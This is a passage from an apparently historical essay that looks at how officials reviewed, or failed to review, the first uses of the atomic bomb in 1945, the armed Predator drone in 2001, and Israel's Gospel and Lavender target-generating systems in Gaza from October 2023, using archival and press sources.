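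The objections to a demonstration were serious in May, when nobody had tested the bomb. Bombs were also scarce. The July schedule provided for two in early August and no more until about 24 August, so a demonstration would have used half the immediate supply. But the risk of failure fell sharply on 16 July, when the plutonium design worked in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Groves estimated the explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. Burr's collection contains no sign that officials then reconsidered a demonstration.

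### Kyoto

Stimson did change one part of the plan by refusing to let the air force bomb Kyoto, which the Target Committee had ranked first and Groves wanted to keep as a target. In an interview in the early 1960s, Groves said that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed. He thought Stimson deserved a statue there, but he also described Stimson's action at length as "interference."

According to his diary, Stimson last discussed Kyoto with Truman on 24 July. He argued that destroying the former capital would be a "wanton act" and might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. Bernstein also sees in Stimson an older morality that opposed the deliberate killing of civilians. On 6 June, for example, Stimson told Truman of his misgivings about area bombing, although in the same conversation he worried about finding suitable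 targets for the atomic bomb.

Stimson succeeded partly because he had the authority to overrule Groves and kept raising the subject. His request was also easy to meet, because it removed Kyoto from the target list without delaying the operation. A demonstration of the bomb or different surrender terms would have required many other people to change their plans.

The veto spared Kyoto, and Nagasaki replaced it as a target. Harrison (1945), a cable to Stimson from his assistant on atomic matters, listed Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata, in that order, on 23 July. Nagasaki appeared in the bombing order two days later. Planners may have studied Nagasaki before then, but it was not among the four targets the Target Committee recommended in May.

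The discussion may also have misled Truman. In his journal for 25 July he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children," and that the target would be "a purely military one." Wellerstein believes Truman meant this and had misunderstood the plan, mistaking the decision to spare Kyoto for a decision to spare civilians. Most scholars are less willing to accept the entry at face value. Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank, among others, allow that he may have been deceiving himself.

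### The order and the two bombings

The air force's senior commanders apparently did not want sole responsibility for dropping atomic bombs on cities, so they asked Marshall, who was at Potsdam, for formal authorization. On 22 July Marshall asked his deputy in Washington, General Thomas Handy, for a draft order. Groves wrote it, Stimson approved the text, and Handy signed it on 25 July.

The order directed the 509th Composite Group, the bomber unit trained for the task, to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. It named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as possible targets. Further bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready," so the crews needed no new order for later bombs. Malloy (2023) calls the order the closest thing to a presidential directive on the bomb's use, but Truman did not sign it. Groves later said that writers who expected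 a formal paper from the president did not understand how the project had worked.

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction." It did not mention an atomic bomb. Japan's prime minister said his government could only ignore the declaration.

Bad weather delayed the first attack by a few days. On 6 August a B-29 bombed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people immediately. On 8 August Stimson briefed Truman on the destruction. As Burr summarizes the record, they discussed Truman's "terrible responsibility," how to treat the Japanese so that they would surrender sooner, and postwar control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same day.

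The next day another B-29 set out for Kokura, could not bomb it, and attacked Nagasaki instead, immediately killing at least 39,000 people. Many more died later in both cities. Frank puts the total between 100,000 and 200,000.

The second bombing received the least review of anything in this sequence. The July order already covered it, so nobody had to ask in the three days between the bombings whether Hiroshima and the Soviet attack had made it unnecessary. Truman may not have expected it so soon. The cable Stimson showed him on 24 July gave dates of about 6 and 24 August, but only for the plutonium design, and Wellerstein thinks Truman may not have understood that a uranium bomb would also be ready in early August.

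Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that officials could have avoided the Nagasaki attack if they had kept control of the schedule in Washington instead of leaving it to Groves. Robert Maddox, who defends the bombings, answers that a second bomb was necessary because Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. His argument might have persuaded Truman, but the order did not require anyone to present it to him.

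### The halt of 10 August

On 10 August Groves reported to Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and that the air force could drop it after 17 August, weather permitting. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had by then offered to surrender if the emperor kept his powers. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids."

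Wellerstein finds that Groves was doing everything he could to have the third bomb ready, though Groves later tried to take credit for the halt.

Truman had not ruled out another attack. On 13 August two officers discussed using atomic bombs to support an invasion. The next day, shortly before Japan's surrender reached him, Truman was weighing a third bomb, according to a British telegram in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). From 10 August, however, the halt required the military to get the president's approval for each use, whereas the July order had let it use bombs as they became available.

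### Whether anyone reviewed the law

Probably nobody carried out a legal review. Burr describes none of the 77 documents in his collection as one, and the Target Committee's eleven agenda items in May did not include the law. His collection is selective, so a lawyer may have given an opinion that it omits. But a formal review would be important evidence in a dispute that historians have pursued for decades, and at least one of them would probably have found it.

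The government had lawyers available. The Office of the Historian's *Issuance of a proclamation calling for the surrender of Japan* lists a memorandum of 9 July by the State Department's legal adviser on the proposed surrender demand. Two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, attended the Interim Committee's last meeting on 19 July, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), but they worked for the committee on postwar legislation. Malloy cites a memorandum of 9 August on identifying the targets as "military in character." Officials requested that memorandum only after the bombings had begun.

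No treaty required a weapons review in 1945, and Article 36 was not adopted until 1977. Lawyers could have applied the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbade attacks on undefended towns, but governments had never adopted the detailed rules on air warfare that jurists drafted in 1923. American bombers had also been burning Japanese cities for months, so a lawyer who objected to the atomic bomb would have had to object to those raids too or explain why they were acceptable. Stimson and Marshall raised only moral and political objections.

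### Choice or momentum

Truman always said he had decided deliberately. In a speech he drafted in December 1945, he called it the most terrible decision a man ever had to make and said he and Stimson had weighed it "most prayerfully." In a later note held by the Truman Library, he described an orderly sequence in which he approved the invasion plan on 18 June, waited for the test, gave Japan a chance to surrender and used the bomb when it refused. Stimson's 1947 magazine article defending the decision became the core of the traditional account.

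The dates partly support Truman. He reviewed the invasion plan on 18 June, and the Potsdam Declaration came eleven days before Hiroshima. The declaration's offer was real, because he could still have cancelled the attack if Japan had accepted. But Handy signed the bombing order the day before the declaration, and the order did not depend on Japan's reply. Truman wrote in his journal on 25 July that he was sure Japan would refuse.

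Some of Truman's critics also think he made a real choice. Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin argue that he chose "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare," and Alperovitz believes that the wish to impress the Soviet Union strongly influenced him. Officials did debate one alternative, promising Japan that it could keep its emperor. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged this on Truman in June, but other senior diplomats opposed it and the final declaration omitted it. However, the debate was about surrender terms, and few documents show anyone presenting such a promise to Truman as a substitute for the bomb.

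The White House meeting of 18 June may be the main occasion on which Truman heard the options side by side. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later recalled proposing that the United States offer to let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb before using it. In another account, he asked why they should not use the bomb. The minutes mention only "certain other matters," so the best evidence that Truman heard these options together comes from postwar recollections.

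Bernstein argues that Truman "never questioned" the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, similarly describes a decision "not to override previous plans." Their account fits the documents better than the traditional one. Groves had a target country and an expected date before Truman's first briefing, and nobody asked Truman in any surviving paper to choose whether to use the bomb. Defenders of the decision can fairly reply that a president may accept a plan because he agrees with it. They can also cite intercepted Japanese messages, which Frank reads as evidence that Japan was not close to surrender. If he is right, a fuller review might have reached the same result, but his evidence bears mainly on whether the bombing was justified, rather than on how carefully Truman considered it.

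Momentum explains only part of the decision, because officials could still change the plan. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list, and Truman stopped the atomic bombing within a day when he chose to. Malloy takes a middle position, arguing that earlier technical decisions and the wish to use the bomb quickly for military and diplomatic reasons overcame officials' reservations about bombing cities. His account allows for officials such as Stimson and Marshall, who had doubts and the power to act on them but mostly let the plan proceed.

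Wellerstein argues that Truman may have approved of an attack on a military target without understanding that it would destroy a city, which complicates both sides of the debate. Truman's remark about children on 10 August is consistent with this, since he had seen reports from Hiroshima by then. But on 21 July, four days before he wrote of a purely military target, he had read Groves's account of the Trinity explosion. He had enough information to suspect that a bomb of that size would kill civilians, and he may have preferred not to think it through.

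## The armed Predator drone, 2000 to 2001

Truman's officials mostly took the use of the atomic bomb for granted, but President George W. Bush's officials argued for months in 2001 about the armed Predator, a small remotely piloted aircraft carrying anti-tank missiles. When al Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September, they still had not agreed who could order a shot. Less than four weeks later, an Air Force crew fired the drone's first missile in combat, and accounts still conflict about who gave the order.

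A pilot and a sensor operator flew the Predator and guided its missiles by laser, so it was not an autonomous weapon, unlike the drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets. It had been a surveillance aircraft since 1994, so arming it put a familiar system to a new use.

### The decision to arm it

The idea came out of NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. Predators could fly below the clouds and film Serbian vehicles, but controllers watching the video found it nearly impossible to talk fighter pilots onto the targets. General John Jumper, who commanded American air forces in Europe, suggested fitting the drone with a laser to mark targets for other aircraft. Engineers had a laser-equipped Predator flying within three weeks, according to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011).

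After the war the Air Force took the lasers off because there was no official requirement for them. Jumper, by then the head of Air Combat Command, was furious when he found out. On 1 May 2000 his command announced that it would arm the Predator, calling this "the next logical step."

The work went to Big Safari, an Air Force office whose job was to get equipment to users fast and which was largely exempt from the usual studies, tests and reviews. Its staff favoured the Hellfire, an Army missile weighing about 100 pounds, because thousands were already in stock. The Air Force's own candidates were years from production. In July planners offered Jumper a nine-month programme with medium technical risk or a three-month one with high risk. He told them to do both and gave them $3 million, slightly more than the combined cost.

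Jumper wanted to hit targets that would move before a bomber could arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of documents from Whittle's research, his plan at first had nothing to do with the CIA, which was considering using unarmed Predators to find Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda. But Whittle suspects that the project became so urgent that summer because the White House was pressing to get bin Laden.

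### Congress and the missile treaty

One of the legal questions that held up the project in 2000 was about the budget, and none concerned whom the drone might kill. The Air Force needed approval from congressional leaders to start work that its earlier spending requests had not mentioned. On 30 August Air Force lawyers forbade all hands-on work until the approval arrived, which stopped the project for ten days. Congressional leaders agreed on 21 September, three months after planners had warned Jumper about the requirement.

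The arms-control question took longer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,300 miles. *Hellfire Meets Predator*, Air & Space Magazine's excerpt from Whittle's later book, quotes the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight and was "a weapon-delivery vehicle." An armed Predator took off from the ground with nobody on board, flew on wings and delivered weapons. The State Department's general counsel concluded that the treaty banned it.

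Air Force officers saw the opinion as a threat to every armed drone they hoped to build. In September Jumper urged General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, not to allow it "to stand or to ripen." The engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator until the Pentagon ruled on the treaty, so they took the wings off one, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from a missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all they could, and the project stopped for nine and a half weeks.

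On 21 December the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Jacques Gansler, certified that the armed Predator complied with the treaty, as a Pentagon committee, the Compliance Review Group, had found. According to the National Security Archive, the committee made that finding after Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, intervened. Clarke, who had worked at the State Department when diplomats negotiated the treaty, argued that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas the Predator was a platform with landing gear, designed to come home. *Warplanes* (Cole, 2000), a note on a military news site, had already reported on 2 August that the drone was considered legal for that reason.

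Clarke's reading makes sense, because most people would not call an aircraft that returns to base a missile. But the quoted definition does not mention returning, so the State Department's reading was at least arguable. The Pentagon's written reasons remain classified. The review took six months from the first warning to the ruling and did not change the weapon. The department that wanted the drone also made the final finding, against the advice of the State Department's lawyer.

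Whittle's history mentions no weapons review under humanitarian law. Lawyers may have thought one unnecessary, because Army helicopters had fired Hellfires in combat since 1991 and the Predator had flown for years.

### The tests

On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a mountain at China Lake, a Navy test range in California, and launched an inert Hellfire at a tank three miles away. They mainly wanted to know whether the launch would damage the drone. On 16 February they fired an inert missile from a Predator in flight over Nevada and hit the tank's turret about six inches from its centre. They fired a live one five days later, and by the end of May they were shooting from 15,000 feet, the Predator's normal altitude.

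Killing a person inside a building proved harder than hitting a tank. The CIA paid for an adobe building to stand in for bin Laden's house, and the team fired at plywood figures inside it. Because the missile's charge was designed to pierce armour, the missile punched through the wall and burrowed into the ground. Anyone not hit directly, or nearly so, would probably have survived. The building was sturdier than it should have been, which makes the result less certain, but the team began asking the Army for a warhead that would throw out more fragments, which would also endanger bystanders over a wider area.

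The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, judged the spring tests inadequate and found that the missile planned through mid-2001 could not hit a moving vehicle. The Predator was also unreliable. The Pentagon's chief tester called the unarmed version "not operationally effective or suitable" after trials in October 2000. Jumper told the commission he would be shocked if any programme since the 1980s had moved faster.

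### Who would pay and who would fire

The CIA's interest grew after September 2000, when an unarmed Predator twice filmed a tall man in a white robe, probably bin Laden, at a compound near Kandahar, Afghanistan. At the second sighting, no submarine was in position to launch a cruise missile. An armed drone could have fired at once if someone had had the authority to order the strike.

The agencies spent much of 2001 arguing about the cost. A Predator cost about $3 million, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wanted the CIA to pay for any lost on its missions. The CIA disagreed. A similar dispute over the unarmed flights had ended only when the White House imposed a division of the costs. On 11 July 2001 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the agencies to agree on cost-sharing by 1 August and to deploy Predators capable of being armed by 1 September.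 His superior, Condoleezza Rice, told the commission that this attempt failed and that she eventually had to step in.

Also on 11 July, the Air Force told ten key members of Congress by letter that it was moving $2.275 million "to complete the Hellfire demonstration." According to the National Security Archive, the real purpose was to prepare armed drones for a possible mission to kill bin Laden. The letters therefore gave Congress notice of the spending but no chance to consider the mission.

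George Tenet, the director of the CIA, doubted that he should operate an armed drone. He asked who would take the shot, what the chain of command was, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military control. Two senior colleagues said that either of them would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do so.

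On 1 August the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main security agencies, concluded that the CIA could lawfully use the Predator to kill bin Laden or one of his deputies. Its members reasoned that such a strike would be self-defence and would not violate the presidential ban on assassination. This was the closest anyone came that summer to a legal review of the drone's actual use. The conclusion's standing is uncertain because the White House could later find no formal summary of the meeting, and Whittle writes that policymakers were still divided on the point in September. The committee left its members' superiors to decide who would pay, who would authorize a strike and who would fire the missile.

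### From 4 September to 11 September

Those superiors, the cabinet-level Principals Committee, held their first meeting on al Qaeda on 4 September. According to a transcript on American Rhetoric, Clarke later testified that the subject had been ready for them in July, but their calendar was full and many of them went on holiday in August.

Rice's staff had told her that the armed Predator was not ready, and she talked about possibly using it in the spring of 2002. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill was nervous about the implications of trying to kill an individual. Secretary of State Colin Powell doubted that bin Laden would be as easy to target as others suggested, while Wolfowitz preferred a larger air strike. They also discussed whether the CIA or the Pentagon should have authority to fire. The head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had advised Tenet beforehand that the principals would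 have to decide whether Rice, Tenet, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or someone else would give the order.

The meeting ended without a decision on who would control the drone or have the authority to fire, and the commission's account mentions no agreement on cost. Rice concluded that the country needed the armed drone but that the aircraft was not ready. In her view, the military could consider it among its options, and the CIA should consider reconnaissance flights without weapons.

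A week later, shortly after the second hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center, Big Safari's director began calling his team to tell them to pack. Within days they were in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. Whittle describes no further meeting about money, legality or whether the drone was ready. The attacks had made a $3 million aircraft seem cheap, Tenet dropped his objections, and nobody was prepared to wait until spring.

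Officials decided that the Air Force and the CIA would share control of the drone. An Air Force unit under an Air Force colonel flew it for the CIA from a ground station on the agency's campus in Langley, Virginia, by satellite and transatlantic cable. The Air Force issued the unit's formal orders on 18 September without explaining its mission. Sharing control left room for confusion over whose order the crew should obey.

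### The first night

The bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October. *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) describes the night almost hour by hour. A Predator watched a compound near Kandahar belonging to Mullah Mohammed Omar, whose Taliban governed most of the country and sheltered bin Laden. American planners decided against bombing the compound because they feared killing innocent people. After two hours, men left in three vehicles, and the officers in command were sure that Omar was in one of them. The convoy entered Kandahar at 1:10 a.m. local time and soon stopped at another compound, where some of the men went inside.

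General Tommy Franks, who led the war from Central Command's headquarters in Florida, could see the drone's video, as could the CIA and senior officers at the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Charles Wald, who ran the air campaign from Saudi Arabia, couldn't see it from his desk, because the Americans had put his screen in the building next door to hide the drone from French and Saudi officers sitting nearby. He also had no way to speak directly to the crew.

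At 2:12 a.m. Wald's deputy, David Deptula, asked for a direct line to the CIA. The next fighter-bombers would arrive at about 3:10. Deptula then learned that Franks intended to decide for himself whether the planes should bomb, a decision Deptula thought belonged to Wald. Wald was less surprised, because Bush and Rumsfeld had told Franks before the war that civilian deaths or damaged mosques could turn potential friends into enemies.

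Then a voice nobody recognized said over a speakerphone, "Cleared to fire." Wald assumed that someone was clearing the fighter-bombers and ordered them to stop, but the clearance was for the Predator. Its missile hit a vehicle outside. According to Whittle's earlier history, it killed a couple of men, presumably Omar's bodyguards. The Dispatch's *How the U.S. Drone Warfare Program Evolved Over Two Decades* reports that several guards died and the compound was untouched. Omar escaped and died of natural causes in 2013.

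Whittle's 2011 history, citing Franks's memoir, says that Franks ordered the shot. The Intercept (2015), summarizing research by the journalist Chris Woods, reports that nobody is exactly sure who ordered it and describes conflicting orders among the CIA, the Air Force, Central Command and the White House. Both could be partly right, since Franks may have given an order that Wald's staff never heard. Accounts also differ on the place. Deptula told Public Radio Tulsa (2016) that the men had gone into a series of small adobe huts, whereas Whittle's 2014 account puts them in the middle of Kandahar. Wald was so angry that he prepared to threaten to call off the whole opening air campaign unless he got control of the drone, according to Woods in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*.

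### The dispute over the lawyer

The best-known explanation for Omar's escape is that a lawyer objected to the strike. Seymour Hersh, citing unnamed officials, reported in the *New Yorker* that October that Franks refused to bomb the building because his judge advocate, the command's legal adviser, did not like the idea. Critics concluded that legal caution had let the enemy's leader escape on the first night of the war. Their case was reasonable, because Omar was arguably a lawful target as the Taliban's leader, the drone had followed the convoy for some time, and a legal adviser's hesitation can in effect prevent a strike when the target may soon leave.

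On the opposite reading, the advice prevented an unjustified strike. The video could not show who else was in the building, and Deptula recalled that commanders were considering a 1,000-pound bomb. If families were inside, such a bomb might have killed them all, and the intelligence that placed Omar there could have been wrong. A lawyer who raised these points would have been using the strike review as intended.

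Hersh's unnamed officials are weak evidence of what the lawyer advised. Neither of Whittle's accounts mentions a lawyer, and they suggest other reasons for the failure. Bush and Rumsfeld had made civilian harm a strategic concern before the war began, so Franks had reason to hold back whatever his lawyer advised. At 2:12 a.m. the next bombers were about an hour away, and the missile then probably warned everyone in the building. Whittle blames the lost opportunity on confusion over the drone's first deployment, which fits the known events better than the lawyer's advice does.

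The decision not to bomb seems defensible given what commanders knew, although nobody can show that it saved lives without knowing who was inside. A quicker review would have needed rules agreed in advance on how certain the identification had to be, which buildings were off limits and who could clear the crew to fire. Officials had discussed the last of these all summer without settling it.

### What the first use fixed

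The failed attempt did not slow the weapon's fielding. On 12 December 2001, less than ten weeks after the first shot, Jumper, by then the Air Force chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator. Congress provided $167.6 million to add missiles and new sensors to the existing fleet and buy four more aircraft. The Air Force did not declare the Predator formally ready for operations until March 2005.

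The CIA and the military also continued to share control after the first night. In November 2002 a CIA Predator followed a vehicle carrying six suspected terrorists in Yemen. Common Dreams (2012) quotes Central Command's deputy commander, Michael DeLong, who recalled that Tenet phoned him and asked, "You going to make the call?" DeLong said he would, and gave the order to shoot. The strike killed all six men, including an American citizen. According to Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, Bush signed a secret order that year that explicitly addressed targeted killing by drone. If Armitage's date is right, Bush signed it at least twelve weeks after the first strike.

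## Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza from October 2023

Hamas-led gunmen broke into southern Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023, killing up to 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Within hours, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of people and places. American officials, by contrast, had spent the summer of 2001 arguing over who could fire the Predator's missile. Israel's air force went through much of its list of prepared targets within days, and intelligence officers relied on software to find more.

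The best known systems were the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) for buildings and Lavender for people, both decision-support tools that existed before the war. From October 2023, officers relied on them more heavily and could put more civilians at risk in a strike.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke anonymously. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, rests on the accounts of six intelligence officers who served in the war. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in the New York Times, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems,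 according to *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary by the Israeli news site Ynet. Some officers may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three investigations may not be fully independent. The army disputes much of what they reported.

### The order of 7 October

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. the military leadership issued an order letting mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order also let them attack the lowest-ranking fighters, even at home among relatives and neighbours. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, but the limit rarely reached ten or more. The military's protocols had four risk levels, allowing zero, five, ten and 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level standard.

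+972 Magazine's sources put the early limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant at 15 or 20. One of them, a senior officer called B., remembered the limit falling to five after a week and then rising again. Kingsley does not report this change.

Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, had to approve attacks that would endanger more than 100 civilians, according to four officers involved in target selection. The military got this approval on a few occasions to kill Hamas leaders, including Ibrahim Biari. The strike that killed him in late October also killed at least 125 other people, by the estimate of Airwars, a conflict monitor in London. For strikes within the limit of 20 civilians, an officer needed a senior commander's authorization only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or a clinic, and commanders regularly gave it.

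Under a further order issued at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, all strikes together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Officials described this cap as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the reporters that mid-ranking officers might see it as a quota. The leadership removed the cap two days later, leaving no cumulative limit.

A senior officer said the military acted in haste because Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. That justifies quick decisions about gunmen still inside Israel, but it is a weaker reason for bombing a low-ranking fighter asleep at home in Gaza some weeks later. Yet the military took 29 days, until 5 November, to require special permission for endangering more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to its troops. By late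 January it required such permission for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. An expiry date in the original order would have forced the leadership to review the limit sooner.

A limit on expected civilian deaths can be lawful if it only determines which officer may approve an attack. That officer must still weigh each attack under the rule of proportionality. An officer in a target operation room told +972 Magazine that this weighing did not happen, and that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so much civilian harm. The army replied that it assesses every target individually. American practice was much stricter in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, recalled needing special permission from the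 head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit for low-level commanders was typically zero.

### From data to a proposed target

According to Ynet's report on the Post's investigation, analysts before the war had to support each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated each target before it entered the "target bank". The work was slow. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that its new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021, and the army attacked half of them.

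The Gospel combines information such as intercepted phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals. Hundreds of predictive algorithms search this data. Some compare years of satellite images to find small changes in the ground that might indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. A former military leader said this compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the same investigation, the software then gives the coordinates of a possible target, an analyst vets the recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

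Early reports may have exaggerated what the Gospel could do. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is unlikely that the army had an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as those reports described. The Post's sources also described software with ordinary weaknesses. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and an internal audit found that the system could not tell such conversations from talk about fruit.

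Lavender analyzes surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, according to +972 Magazine. Its developers trained it on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group, to identify characteristics that militants tended to share. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone numbers or addresses could raise the score. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

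A source who worked with the data scientists said they had also trained Lavender on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on these employees would tend to give high scores to other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

The air force needed a location for each marked person before it could bomb him. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, followed these people and alerted an officer when one entered his family home. Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

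Officers then had to estimate how many civilians were in the building. In the most careful version they hacked the target's phone to listen to people near him and tried to trace the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. More often, Kingsley reports, they relied on a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. It then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

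expected occupants = prewar residents × share of the neighbourhood still present

On 16 November 2023 a strike on the edge of Gaza City hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood had stayed, the model would have predicted four people in the house. Dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people there, at least 42 of whom they said died. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel. Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even trying to trace the residents' phones might have made the house appear empty.

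The estimates also went out of date quickly. In mid-November the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer whose location nobody had checked for seven hours. He had left, and the strike killed two women. From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but for several weeks little or nothing changed. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

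People still made most of the formal decisions, including setting Lavender's threshold, choosing whom to track, picking the bomb and approving the strike. But they had less information of their own to question the software's proposals, and they were under pressure to produce more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that their superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. A former member of the target division, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, compared the work to a factory where superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

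### The army's account

The army says it does not let software choose targets. According to its own description (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026), the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender is a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The army denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom officers may attack. It says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides separately whether to strike. An intelligence official told the Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation.

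In April 2024, the army had more broadly denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one (The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the unit had used it in 2021 to identify Hamas missile squad commanders.

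However, 16 soldiers and officials described Lavender to Kingsley as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the army's account. The name may cover both a database and the scores that software adds to it.

The larger disagreement is about how officers used Lavender. Both accounts may be partly true, because the army mainly describes its rules and the anonymous officers describe their work. Some officers told Kingsley they confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough confirmation. The army answered that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

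That safeguard works only if superiors can see how the analyst identified the target. A former senior officer told the Post that intelligence reports often did not show whether information came from people or from AI, and another doubted that those who wrote the reports always knew. A commander reading such a report could approve a name without realizing that no analyst had checked it.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process and that more careful work follows. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts their view with that of the anonymous officers and notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. Mimran and Dahan may well be right about the written procedure, but an early step can still determine the outcome if nobody rechecks its result, which is what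 the officers in some units described.

### The 20-second check

B., who used Lavender during the war, told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target at this stage and handled dozens a day. He mainly checked that the person was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

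The check would miss an error that B. called common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. Lavender also sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name, and the check would miss these errors too.

The 20 seconds covered only part of the review, because an assessment of expected civilian harm came afterwards. Kingsley found that practices varied, which suggests that other units took longer to confirm a target. B. may also have remembered the time as shorter than it was. But +972 Magazine's other sources described the same single check, and one said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp".

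Lack of time explains the 20-second checks less than it seems to, because even 90 of them take only half an hour. B. could have spent longer on each name unless other duties filled his day. Another officer defended the short checks because he thought a senior commander deserved an intelligence officer's time, but that for a junior militant the software's margin of error and the resulting civilian deaths were acceptable.

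His position makes more sense when applied to the whole list, which +972 Magazine put at up to 37,000 people. By the division in the first section, 12 reviewers on 12-hour shifts could give every name 20 seconds in about a day and a half. An hour per name would take 257 days. Anyone who thinks the army had to be able to strike every low-ranking fighter in Gaza within weeks will therefore find it hard to demand an hour per name. But the leadership chose to pursue that many people and could have shortened the list.

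### The error arithmetic

The 10 per cent error rate also comes from +972 Magazine's sources. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Lavender had previously been only an auxiliary tool, so this approval was itself a first-use decision. The sample check is the only test the sources described that took place before the approval.

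The number of mistakes that survive a check follows from three inputs:

errors left = names × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

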